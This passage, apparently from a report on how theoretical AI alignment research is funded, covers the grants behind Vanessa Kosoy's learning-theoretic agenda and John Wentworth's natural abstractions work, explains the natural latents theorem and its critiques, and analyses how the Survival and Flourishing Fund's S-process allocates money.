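Kosoy then sought about a year's funding on Manifund to hire and train a third researcher and write papers with them. Her proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, closed with $0 raised and no comments. The page has no date, but it describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel. ALTER reported in July 2025 that Szucs had left to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment, and the page was online by March 2026, so Kosoy probably wrote it between those dates.

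Manifund asks applicants what they have raised in the past 12 months. Kosoy answered that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year and named five sources:

- ARIA
- a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, a charity that has housed several effective altruism projects
- the LTFF
- MIRI
- the SFF

One of Kosoy's five funding sources was a private donor who had won a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes.

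It is hard to infer much from the $0. Potential donors may have doubted the research, but they could also see that the group already had several funders and had spent $400,000 in a year. The size of the request may also have been an obstacle, since the limits on regrants meant that a year's salary with overheads could easily have needed two or three regrantors to agree. The proposal received no comments, which suggests that few people considered it closely enough to reject it on its merits.

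What the proposal does show is that the usual description of this programme, as something the SFF, the LTFF and Manifund keep alive, is only partly right. The SFF and the LTFF both contributed. Manifund is not among the five sources and contributed nothing to the new position. The description also leaves out ARIA, whose awards were probably larger than the SFF's. These are the awards since 2023 that have published amounts and were meant mainly for Kosoy's programme:

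| Funder and date | Amount | Recipient and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, 2023 | $316,900 | ALTER, for learning theory |
| ARIA, September 2024 | £345,117 (about $460,000) | Ashgro, 12 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $140,000 | CORAL through Ashgro, general support |
| ARIA, probably July or August 2025 | £343,754 to £417,729 (about $460,000 to $560,000) | Ashgro, 12 to 18 months |

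The last row is less certain than the others. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists a second project led by Kosoy, "Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda", this time under CORAL's name. It is one of 15 "opportunity seeds", small projects with budgets of up to £500,000. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists three grants to Ashgro under that heading, for £417,729, £397,258 and £343,754, without naming the projects. CORAL's grant is probably one of the three, since Ashgro also handled CORAL's SFF money.

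If so, ARIA has committed between $920,000 and just over $1 million to the programme, about twice the $456,900 from Lightspeed and the SFF together. The comparison leaves out the personal grants from MIRI and the LTFF, the donor lottery, and whatever part of ALTER's earlier general funding went to Kosoy's work. Even so, ARIA would remain the larger funder unless Tallinn gave a lot of money that isn't recorded.

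Some of the five sources also depended partly on the same donor. Tallinn funded the SFF's awards, and the SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge. If Tallinn had lost interest in this kind of research, more than one of Kosoy's sources could have had less money to give. ARIA's decisions did not depend on him, so its support is more valuable to the group than the amount alone would suggest.

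### Whether Open Philanthropy paid for any of it

In July 2025 ALTER thanked Open Philanthropy for a direct grant towards the coming year's work, but said the money was only for AI policy. In their accounts, neither Kosoy nor ALTER mentions a direct grant from Open Philanthropy to Kosoy, to CORAL or for the learning-theoretic agenda.

That restriction may not mean that Open Philanthropy decided against funding the mathematics. It looks deliberate, because the grant paid only for policy work at an organisation that had until recently employed a theorist. But Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation by the time ALTER announced the grant, so Open Philanthropy may never have received a proposal for the mathematics.

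Open Philanthropy's money could have reached Kosoy earlier through MIRI. It gave MIRI grants in 2016, 2017 and 2019 that totaled $6.9 million and could be spent on MIRI's general work. The last grant was still running when Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Open Philanthropy may therefore have helped pay for the early theory without choosing to fund it. How much it paid, if anything, depends on what MIRI was giving Kosoy in those years.

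Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached Kosoy's work through the LTFF, which had received money from it to regrant. In both cases, someone other than Open Philanthropy decided that the work was worth supporting.

### Money for 2026

CORAL began 2026 with its second ARIA award and whatever remained of the SFF's $140,000. ALTER (2025) reported in December that research by Kosoy and several others was continuing, and ARIA still listed the project as active in mid-2026. According to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), the agency paid Ashgro about £292,000 between January and March for several projects, but signed no new grant with it.

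At the rate Kosoy reported, $140,000 covers about four months of the group's spending, so the ARIA award matters a great deal. Counting from their award dates, the shortest of the three possible ARIA grants would have run out in July 2026, another in November, and the longest will end in January 2027.

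## Natural abstractions: the hypothesis, the theorem and the grants

Kosoy's agenda is mainly about how an ideal agent should learn and choose. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies the concepts an agent would use to think about the world. His programme, natural abstractions, fits the usual account of small-donor funding better than hers does, since nearly all its known money has come from the LTFF and the SFF.

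### The hypothesis

No mind can keep track of every atom in a tree, so anything that thinks about trees has to work with a summary. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) claimed that the information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. He also claimed that these summaries are the objects and concepts people already use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

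*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of the programme, illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise soon swamps any effect that movement could have. A dog chasing the same cat would need the same two facts, although its goal is different.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because a designer who wants an AI to protect people has to attach that goal to something inside the AI, which may have nothing that corresponds to "person". If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI probably has the concept already, and the designer then has to find it and point the AI's goals at it. In an earlier essay, "Alignment By Default", Wentworth argued for a non-negligible chance that a trained model would adopt human concepts closely enough to be aligned without much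 special effort.

The evidence is mixed. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they didn't already divide the world in roughly the way adults do. Neural networks often contain recognisable human concepts, and researchers can often match up the internal representations of different networks. But Chan, Lang and Jenner also cite work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple algebraic task. It is hard to doubt a weak version of the hypothesis, that most ways of summarising the world are useless and no sensible mind would learn them, but it is much less clear how far the useful ones overlap.

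### What makes a concept "natural"

Two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal parts. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell therefore looked for a mathematical condition under which a concept in one model must also be present in the other, and published their answer in September 2025.

They start with two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable, Λ. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

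- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two observations are independent. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is at least approximately redundant. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk's molecules by studying the other's, so temperature also mediates between the two chunks.

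Everything in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) builds on one theorem: any variable that mediates between the observations determines every variable that is redundant across them. For discrete variables, the proof takes a few lines. Let Λ be a mediator, and let R be a redundant variable, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

1. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
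2. Both of these equal R, so R is independent of itself.
3. If R has some value r with probability p, independence requires p = p × p. So p is either 0 or 1.
4. R therefore has only one possible value once Λ is fixed, which means that Λ determines R.

Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different latents, both of which mediate. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem Bob's latent determines it. Alice can be sure of this without looking inside Bob's model.

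Only natural latents give her that guarantee. Bob could have used X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if she could recover it from X₁ alone. He could also have used X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

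### The approximate version

Exact natural latents are rare, because some function of one part of the world would have to match some function of another part perfectly. Two thermometers in the same gas don't quite agree. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version with errors measured in bits:

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H(R | Λ) is the average uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known. The first error, ε_med, measures how far the observations are from being independent given Λ. The second, ε_red, is the average uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one observation, taken for whichever observation leaves the most. Small failures of the two conditions therefore lead to only a small failure of the conclusion. Without this tolerance for error, the theorem would apply to almost nothing outside mathematics.

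A coin shows how small the errors can be. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 25 flips. Given the coin's bias the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. For redundancy, someone who sees one batch should guess 0.8 if there are at least 13 heads and 0.2 otherwise. The guess is wrong if a 0.2 coin produces 13 or more heads:

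Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00037

That is about a 1 in 2,700 chance, and by symmetry the same is true for a 0.8 coin. The two batches indicate different biases about 1 time in 1,350.

Uncertainty about the bias starts at 1 bit, and one batch reduces it to about 0.0017 bits on average. The theorem limits the uncertainty that remains given any exact mediator to about 0.0034 bits. So if Bob explains the two batches with his own variable, that variable must determine the bias almost perfectly, even if Bob has never thought about bias.

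The result depends heavily on how the flips are grouped into observations. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, a guess based on one of them would be wrong 20% of the time, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The theorem's limit would then be 1.44 bits, which is useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

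The coin is also a favourable case because its two possible biases are far apart. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and the redundant variable is whether a batch of 1,000 flips came out mostly heads. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other came out mostly heads. That is over 30 times as much as in the easier example, even with 40 times as many flips. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

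### The 2023 critique and how much of it still applies

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review more than two years before this paper, when most of the theory existed as informal posts. They liked the general direction, but their main complaint was that readers could easily overestimate what the theorems supported.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separated the claim that many minds share the same abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of an abstraction. The theorems were about redundant information, and none of them showed that evolution or machine learning would produce minds that use it. Wentworth had also described the claim about small summaries as "basically proven", although the theorems didn't address the size of the summaries. He replied that he had been overexcited and made too strong a claim.

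The 2025 paper doesn't close this gap. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited internal bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. It is plausible that training might favour natural latents for this reason, but they don't prove that any training process does so.

They made more progress on a problem with infinite limits. Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem concerns information passing through a long chain of systems. In the limit of infinite distance, the chain either preserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely. The critics pointed out that most useful concepts fall somewhere in between. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later conceded that finite cases had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem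 covers them, with explicit bounds on the error and a full proof.

Critics also objected that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so their positions share the information about which side they are on. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy would disappear. Wentworth answered that physics strongly favours dividing the world into local patches, and that an agent's senses won't normally mix the states of five distant places. One of the critics was not convinced, since physicists find it quite reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass.

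Wentworth and Lorell do not resolve this disagreement. They assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. That assumption is probably harmless for two humans, but for a human and an AI with very different inputs, such agreement is part of what the hypothesis is meant to explain.

The most serious remaining gap, at least for anyone who wants to read an AI's concepts, is that information theory ignores how a system stores its information. Cryptographers use one-way permutations, which make data easy to scramble but infeasible to unscramble. The scrambled data still determines the original, so information theory treats the two as equivalent. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not that anyone could feasibly calculate one from the other. Wentworth accepted this point in 2023 and said that encoding was his main focus,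 but the 2025 theorem is still stated purely in terms of information.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A very capable AI that predicts some part of the world much better than people do breaks this condition for that part. The theorem therefore applies best to ordinary things that people and the AI both predict well, and less well to the unfamiliar domains where people would most want a translation.

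### Experiments and later theory

Wentworth had described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and had developed much of the theory to test it. The critics worried that there had been no major test nearly two years after he announced the project. He had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. He said he aimed to reach the right answers quickly rather than to produce easily defended proofs or experiments, and that it was a mistake to formalise ideas before finding the right formal setting.

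The critics thought he undervalued precision, even given his own goals. He had hoped that a mathematician would clean up some of his arguments. Chan, Lang and Jenner were the first to write out two of his main theorems in full, about 18 months after he sketched them.

The 2025 paper answers the complaint about precision but contains no experiment on an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's work, including a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, as evidence that networks converge on shared representations. So the best empirical support for the hypothesis comes from researchers outside the programme who didn't need its theorems. That helps the hypothesis, but makes it harder to say what the theory has added to the search for evidence.

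Kosoy proposed a different addition in a later review of the critique. She argued that if all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory should study learning, including how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn. She also saw a link with her own conjecture about physicalist agents coming to agree. The conjecture covers the agents' beliefs but not how they represent them, so by itself it would not solve the encoding problem either.

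The Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on natural abstractions. Its *Natural abstractions* page lists Wentworth and Lorell's paper alongside *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, and work on causality between levels of abstraction by Scott Garrabrant, Lang, Eisenstat and others. Lang, one of the three critics, has gone on to help develop a related theory.

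Looking back, another author of the review thought that people discussed natural abstractions much less than they had in 2023. The author guessed that this was because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentored at MATS, and because people were more excited about newer kinds of safety research. The author also regretted not saying more bluntly that Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the author's own views.

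### The grants

Wentworth's grants grew considerably while all this was going on:

| Date | Source | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | LTFF | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction |
| April 2021 | LTFF | $35,000 | Tools to test the hypothesis |
| Second half of 2021 | Private donor, on the LTFF's recommendation | $50,000 | Six months of general research |
| September 2022 | LTFF | $180,000 | One year on applications of natural abstraction |
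| 2023 | LTFF | About $200,000 | No published write-up |
| 2025 | SFF | $258,000 | Research led by Wentworth |
| 2025 | SFF | $230,000 | Research led by Lorell |

The first grant was for work on "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, explained the decision in the fund's November 2019 report. Wentworth had attended a summer programme at MIRI, where researchers were excited about his proposals, and several alignment researchers had recommended him. He was an independent researcher, and his posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, in effect served as his track record. Habryka (2019) gave the posts particular weight because leading researchers had responded to them in substance.

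The fund managers were unusually united in support of the next grant. Four of the six gave it the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't score it, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager who also worked at MIRI, explained the decision. He found the research very exciting and thought that a better understanding of abstraction would help people see how AI models work internally. He did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind much about whether alignment might happen by default. That is odd, because the grant's stated purpose was to test the underlying hypothesis.

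Hubinger would have supported the grant even if he hadn't liked the project. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow ideas that others didn't find exciting. He also relied on the opinions of two other MIRI researchers, Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and considered MIRI's staff good judges of agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy took almost the opposite approach in 2016, when it asked outside academics to assess MIRI's papers. Hubinger and his colleagues understood the work far better than most outsiders could have, but they also shared the assumption that agent foundations was worth doing. Someone who doubted that assumption would have learned little from their enthusiasm except that Wentworth was good by the field's standards.

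Later in 2021 the fund recommended a $50,000 grant for six months of open-ended research, which a private donor paid. The managers liked the proposal, but at the time they thought "general research" might include work that a charity couldn't properly fund, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021*. The LTFF itself paid $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka knew little about Eziz and approved the grant mainly because he wanted more people working with Wentworth. In 2022 the fund added $26,342 for two researchers working on modularity in a related programme that Wentworth had started.

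The public explanations stop when the grants become large. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the $180,000 grant in a table with a one-line purpose, but gives no reasons for it. The grant was one of 327 in the period, and the managers had said they were writing shorter explanations because they had more grants and little time. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so some of this grant may have come from Open Philanthropy.

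The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the managers' opinion of Wentworth had risen. The $50,000 award in 2021 already came to $100,000 on an annual basis. In the 2023 report, Habryka said he used 70% of industry pay as a benchmark for stipends, and that self-employed people should generally get 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance. By that standard, $180,000 for a technical researcher isn't extravagant, and the earlier grants look low.

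According to the same report, the LTFF awarded Kosoy $100,000 in April 2023 to cover half her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. Habryka wrote that he had engaged relatively little with her mathematics and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied instead on good references and her contributions to other discussions. So for both programmes, the fund based its decisions mainly on the researcher's reputation among specialists, and far less on any manager's own check of the theorems.

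The 2023 award of about $200,000 is the least well documented of Wentworth's grants. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a few of the 141 grants from that period, but not Wentworth's, and refers readers to an online database for the rest. It also mentions that the fund tends to lean towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. Judging by the 2021 scores, Wentworth's grant probably didn't depend on this tendency.

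By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had taken over as the main known source of funding. It recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for Lorell, both paid through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. Most of this had already been awarded as speculation grants, $200,000 to Wentworth and $130,000 to Lorell, so the round itself added $58,000 and $100,000. Neither recommendation included a matching pledge, so they didn't have to raise money elsewhere to receive it.

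Support for the two awards was fairly broad. Evaluators in the main track accounted for $188,000 and those in the Freedom track for $230,000. The remaining $70,000 came from the calculation that averaged everyone's preferences. In the same round, the SFF recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research programme, more than for Wentworth and Lorell combined, so its interest in theories of abstraction evidently extended beyond Wentworth, who had made the subject popular.

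The seven awards in the table total about $983,000 over six years. ARIA appears to have committed roughly the same amount to Kosoy's programme through two awards made less than a year apart.

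## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process favours projects with one strong supporter

Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and CORAL all received money from the same SFF round in 2025. In the SFF's S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, whereas most grant committees fund proposals their members broadly agree on. This ought to help theoretical alignment research, which few people can judge and many doubt.

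Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2025), a blogger who has evaluated applications in three SFF rounds, explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn set up the SFF largely to have others make his donation decisions, so that people he met would have no reason to ask him for money.

### Getting into a round

Applicants use one form to enter the next funding round and to request a speculation grant, which is a fast advance. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve these advances alone. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, their combined budget, all of it from Jaan Tallinn, was about $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million when the programme began.

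The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees an evaluation only to applicants who have received an advance, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add other applications directly, but rarely do. Researchers without a charity of their own also need a fiscal sponsor, which is why CORAL's money went through Ashgro.

If a speculator advances Y dollars and the round later recommends Z, the applicant receives a further Z − Y dollars, or nothing more if Z is no greater than Y. In 2025, the researcher James Payor received an advance of $210,000 and then a recommendation of $202,000, so he kept the advance and got nothing more.

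Speculators have a reason to predict what the evaluators will like, because the evaluators' ratings determine how much money they get back. After the round, the algorithm uses those ratings to value each advance relative to the most valuable dollar in the round. It multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how much Tallinn wants to spend on the programme. In the SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 advances $50,000. The ratings make the advance worth $33,000 in "best dollars", and the factor is 3, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. With that factor, a speculator breaks even when the evaluators value the money at a third of the best dollar.

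Some speculators support projects the evaluators like much less. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which is looking for a mathematical basis for metaethics, received advances of $260,000 in 2024 and $235,000 in 2025. The evaluators recommended only $53,000 the first time, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $85,000 the second. The institute kept the full advances, so one speculator's support can sometimes matter more than the evaluators' recommendations.

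### How ratings become awards

Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise. A theorist's first $80,000 might pay a salary and be worth a lot, while the next $80,000 would pay for an assistant and be worth less.

The evaluators read each other's notes and meet several times, using software that picks out their largest disagreements. They can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. They only have to skim each eligible application, so they can spend their time on the decisions that discussion might change.

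Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. The algorithm then simulates the allocation in steps of $1,000:

1. The next $1,000 goes to the evaluator Tallinn currently values most.
2. That evaluator's curves send it to the project whose next dollar they value most.
3. The project now has more money, so every evaluator moves further along its curve, where the next dollar is usually worth less. Tallinn's curve for the evaluator moves along too, and someone else may get the next turn.

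Tallinn can still adjust the results. Lightspeed Grants used a similar method in 2023.

Suppose Tallinn trusts two evaluators, A and B, equally and gives each $100,000 to direct. The table shows how much they value each dollar given to an applicant, up to the most the applicant can use.

| Applicant | Most it can use | A's rating | B's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | $80,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
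| Testing laboratory | $120,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Policy group | $120,000 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

A spends its first 80 turns funding the theorist, while B spends its first 80 funding the laboratory. The theorist then has enough, so A switches to the laboratory, and each evaluator gives the laboratory its last $20,000. The theorist ends up with $80,000, the laboratory with $120,000 and the policy group with nothing.

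A committee that ranked the applicants by average rating would give the laboratory $120,000 and the policy group $80,000. The theorist would get nothing.

If both evaluators had given the theorist a 5, the average would be the same, and the S-process would also give the theorist nothing. A project can therefore get less money with mild approval from every evaluator than with strong approval from one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls its evaluators "Recommenders", says its system favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

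A proposal can be far more likely to win one strong supporter than a majority. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has an independent 10% chance of strongly supporting a proposal. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, while the chance that a majority do is about 1 in 20,000. Real evaluators talk to each other and have overlapping views, so these numbers exaggerate the gap.

The same feature helps projects that one evaluator has overrated. In the example, B's zero didn't stop the theorist's grant, and it wouldn't have even if B had thought the research harmful. B's only real option was to change A's mind. Evaluators can publicly disendorse a recommendation, but this doesn't block the money. The company Ovelle Bio still had a $667,000 recommendation in 2025, although at least two evaluators disendorsed it. The only other project with a disendorsement that year was Zig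 Zag Technology, so no evaluator publicly objected to funding CORAL, Wentworth or Eisenstat.

### Theory in the 2025 round

The SFF splits its evaluators into a main track of six and Freedom and Fairness tracks of three each. The two smaller tracks date from 2024, according to the fund's *S-Process Tracks*. The Freedom track is meant to find projects that protect people from concentrated power, but in 2025 evaluators often funded projects outside their track's theme. A Freedom track award for mathematics therefore mostly reflects the preferences of three people.

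The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million in total, although the SFF had expected $2–4 million. The six main track evaluators directed $14.97 million. Each Freedom evaluator therefore had more influence, directing an average of about $4.7 million, compared with about $2.5 million for each main track evaluator.

The round also included a rough test of what averaging would do. The SFF created a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", from the equally weighted average of all twelve evaluators' curves. It directed $3.58 million. The table gives the results for six agent foundations projects and two larger organisations: ACS Research, which studies systems of interacting agents, and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

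| Project | Main track | Freedom track | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research programme | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
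| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $706,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 |

ACS Research and PIBBSS look like projects with one strong supporter, or at most three. The Freedom track, which had three evaluators, accounted for 98% of ACS's award and 99% of PIBBSS's. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, ranked ACS "very highly". The published figures don't separate the three evaluators, so the other two may have agreed with him.

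The six agent foundations projects fit the pattern much less well. All six got money from the Mean, the averaged evaluator, although 57 of the round's 88 projects got none. Together they received $279,000, which was 7.8% of the Mean's money, compared with their 4.3% share of the whole round. Eisenstat's $147,000 was the Mean's fifth-largest award. If these projects had needed a process that rewards unusual tastes, their share of the Mean's money should have been smaller than their share of the round, but it was nearly twice as large.

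One very high rating can still raise a project's average when few evaluators support it. The algorithm design project got $15,000 from the Mean but nothing from the main or Fairness tracks. The 2025 evaluators were also unusually sympathetic to this kind of work. Two of the twelve ran MIRI, and Mowshowitz says he continues to value agent foundations.

The zeros for ACS and PIBBSS are even harder to interpret because the Mean controlled only about 10% of the round's money, and 42% of that went to three organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, was recommended $1.5 million, none of it from the Mean.

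A project can also get nothing from one evaluator because another has already funded it. In 2024 ACS was recommended only $64,000, of which $52,000 came from the Mean. A likely reason is that the Freedom track gave ACS so much that further dollars looked less valuable, since the average opinion of ACS probably didn't collapse in the year its award grew elevenfold. The small amounts from the main track may have the same cause.

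### Matching pledges

Much of the money for the larger organisations came as matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises enough from other donors. The SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 and let each applicant choose a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. An organisation has to raise $4 for every dollar it claims at a rate of 0.25, but only 25 cents at a rate of 4.

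PIBBSS had a matching pledge of $994,000 at a rate of 1, so it had to raise another $994,000 by the end of June 2026 to claim the full amount. The remaining $20,000 of its million-dollar recommendation was a speculation grant it had already received. ACS had a pledge of $306,000 at a rate of 1.5, so it needed $204,000 from other donors by the end of 2025. Its other $400,000 was unconditional.

The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted pledges, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise. This further complicates the comparison with the Mean. Its two largest awards went to FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had both chosen the 0.25 rate.

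None of the six agent foundations projects took a pledge, so they missed the boost but didn't have to find matching donors. This may well have been the better choice for a researcher without fundraising staff. For example, a pledge would have been worth nothing for CORAL's proposal on Manifund.

### Dependence on who evaluates

Critics can fairly object that a project's funding depends too much on who happens to be evaluating. The SFF tells applicants that its evaluators change between rounds and may reach different conclusions. The three publicly named main track evaluators in 2024 included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. None of the three was among the four named in 2025. But Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served in the Freedom track in both years.

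| Project | Main track, 2024 | Main track, 2025 | Freedom track, 2024 | Freedom track, 2025 | Mean, 2024 | Mean, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $0 | $251,000 | $103,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 |
| ACS Research | $0 | $17,000 | $12,000 | $689,000 | $52,000 | $0 |
| MIRI | $0 | $46,000 | $54,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $7,000 | $213,000 | $211,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
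| Timaeus | $343,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Eisenstat's 2024 award is the clearest case of the process helping agent foundations. All $103,000 came from the Freedom track. A year later, the main track and the Mean together added $398,000. The Freedom evaluators may have recognised good work early, or the new main track may have favoured the work more.

The Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment, depended almost entirely on the Freedom track in both years. Mowshowitz, who has helped fund it, thinks its research will probably come to nothing, but that the possible benefit is large and the risk of harm very small. A committee looking for probable successes would have trouble justifying a grant on those grounds. The support was very steady, but Topos could lose it if the SFF chose different Freedom evaluators.

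Changes in personnel are only part of the explanation. ACS had published new work that impressed Mowshowitz, including the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", and the Freedom track directed more than four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024. SFF rounds often exceed their planned size. SFF estimated $10 million for the first half of 2023 and distributed $21 million, and it estimated $10–20 million for the 2025 round, which recommended $34.3 million. A project can therefore receive more because Tallinn decides to spend more, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed.

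The S-process depends on its members, as any committee does, but it gives an unusual project twelve chances to find a supporter. In 2025, Timaeus lost most of its main track money but made up much of the difference from the Freedom track. Having twelve chances helps in a single round, but it is less reassuring to a theorist who needs a salary every year and has to find a supporter each time.

A supporter may also be enthusiastic about a project without having studied its research. Mowshowitz recommends CORAL with high confidence, but says he made "a triage decision" not to look closely at its theory because he lacked time. The LTFF relied on Kosoy's reputation in much the same way. Although the S-process makes it easier for a supporter to back difficult mathematics, it doesn't give them more time to check it.

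### Conflicts of interest

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, were evaluators in the 2025 main track. MIRI was recommended $1.6 million in that round, the third-largest total, but 97% of it came from the Freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track. Evaluators must declare conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to recuse them. A recused evaluator can answer questions about an applicant but can't direct money to it. MIRI's award is consistent with Bourgon and Soares having had no part in it.

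Eisenstat's award is harder to assess. He works at MIRI, which was to receive half of the money, and his support from the main track rose from nothing to $251,000 in the year Bourgon and Soares joined that track. The SFF's announcement doesn't name recused evaluators, so it's unclear from the figures whether either of them contributed. Eisenstat's recent work could also explain the increase. Mowshowitz, who evaluated in a different track, cited Eisenstat's work from 2025 as a reason to keep supporting him.

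Recusal covers direct ties but not shared beliefs. People who have spent years running MIRI will probably value agent foundations more than most evaluators would, even when they have no connection to the applicant. Excluding everyone with such views would leave few people who understand the work.

Recusal can also remove an applicant's strongest supporter. Mowshowitz ranks Lightcone Infrastructure first among the charities he reviewed, but he sits on the board of its former parent organisation. The Freedom track supplied only $26,000 of Lightcone's $1.3 million. Lightcone had plenty of support in the main track, but a theorist who lost their one informed supporter might have had no other backing.

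Five of the nine publicly named evaluators in 2025 were also on the SFF's list of speculators. When the algorithm scores an evaluator's own speculation grant, it leaves out that person's ratings, so evaluators can't use them to increase their own speculation budgets. But someone can still give a project its advance and then support it again in the round, so the same person could be its one strong supporter at both stages.

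The main safeguard is Tallinn's power to choose evaluators, weight their opinions and adjust the results, but this power also leaves him with more control than the process suggests.

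## Lightspeed Grants and Manifund: fast money for speculative theory

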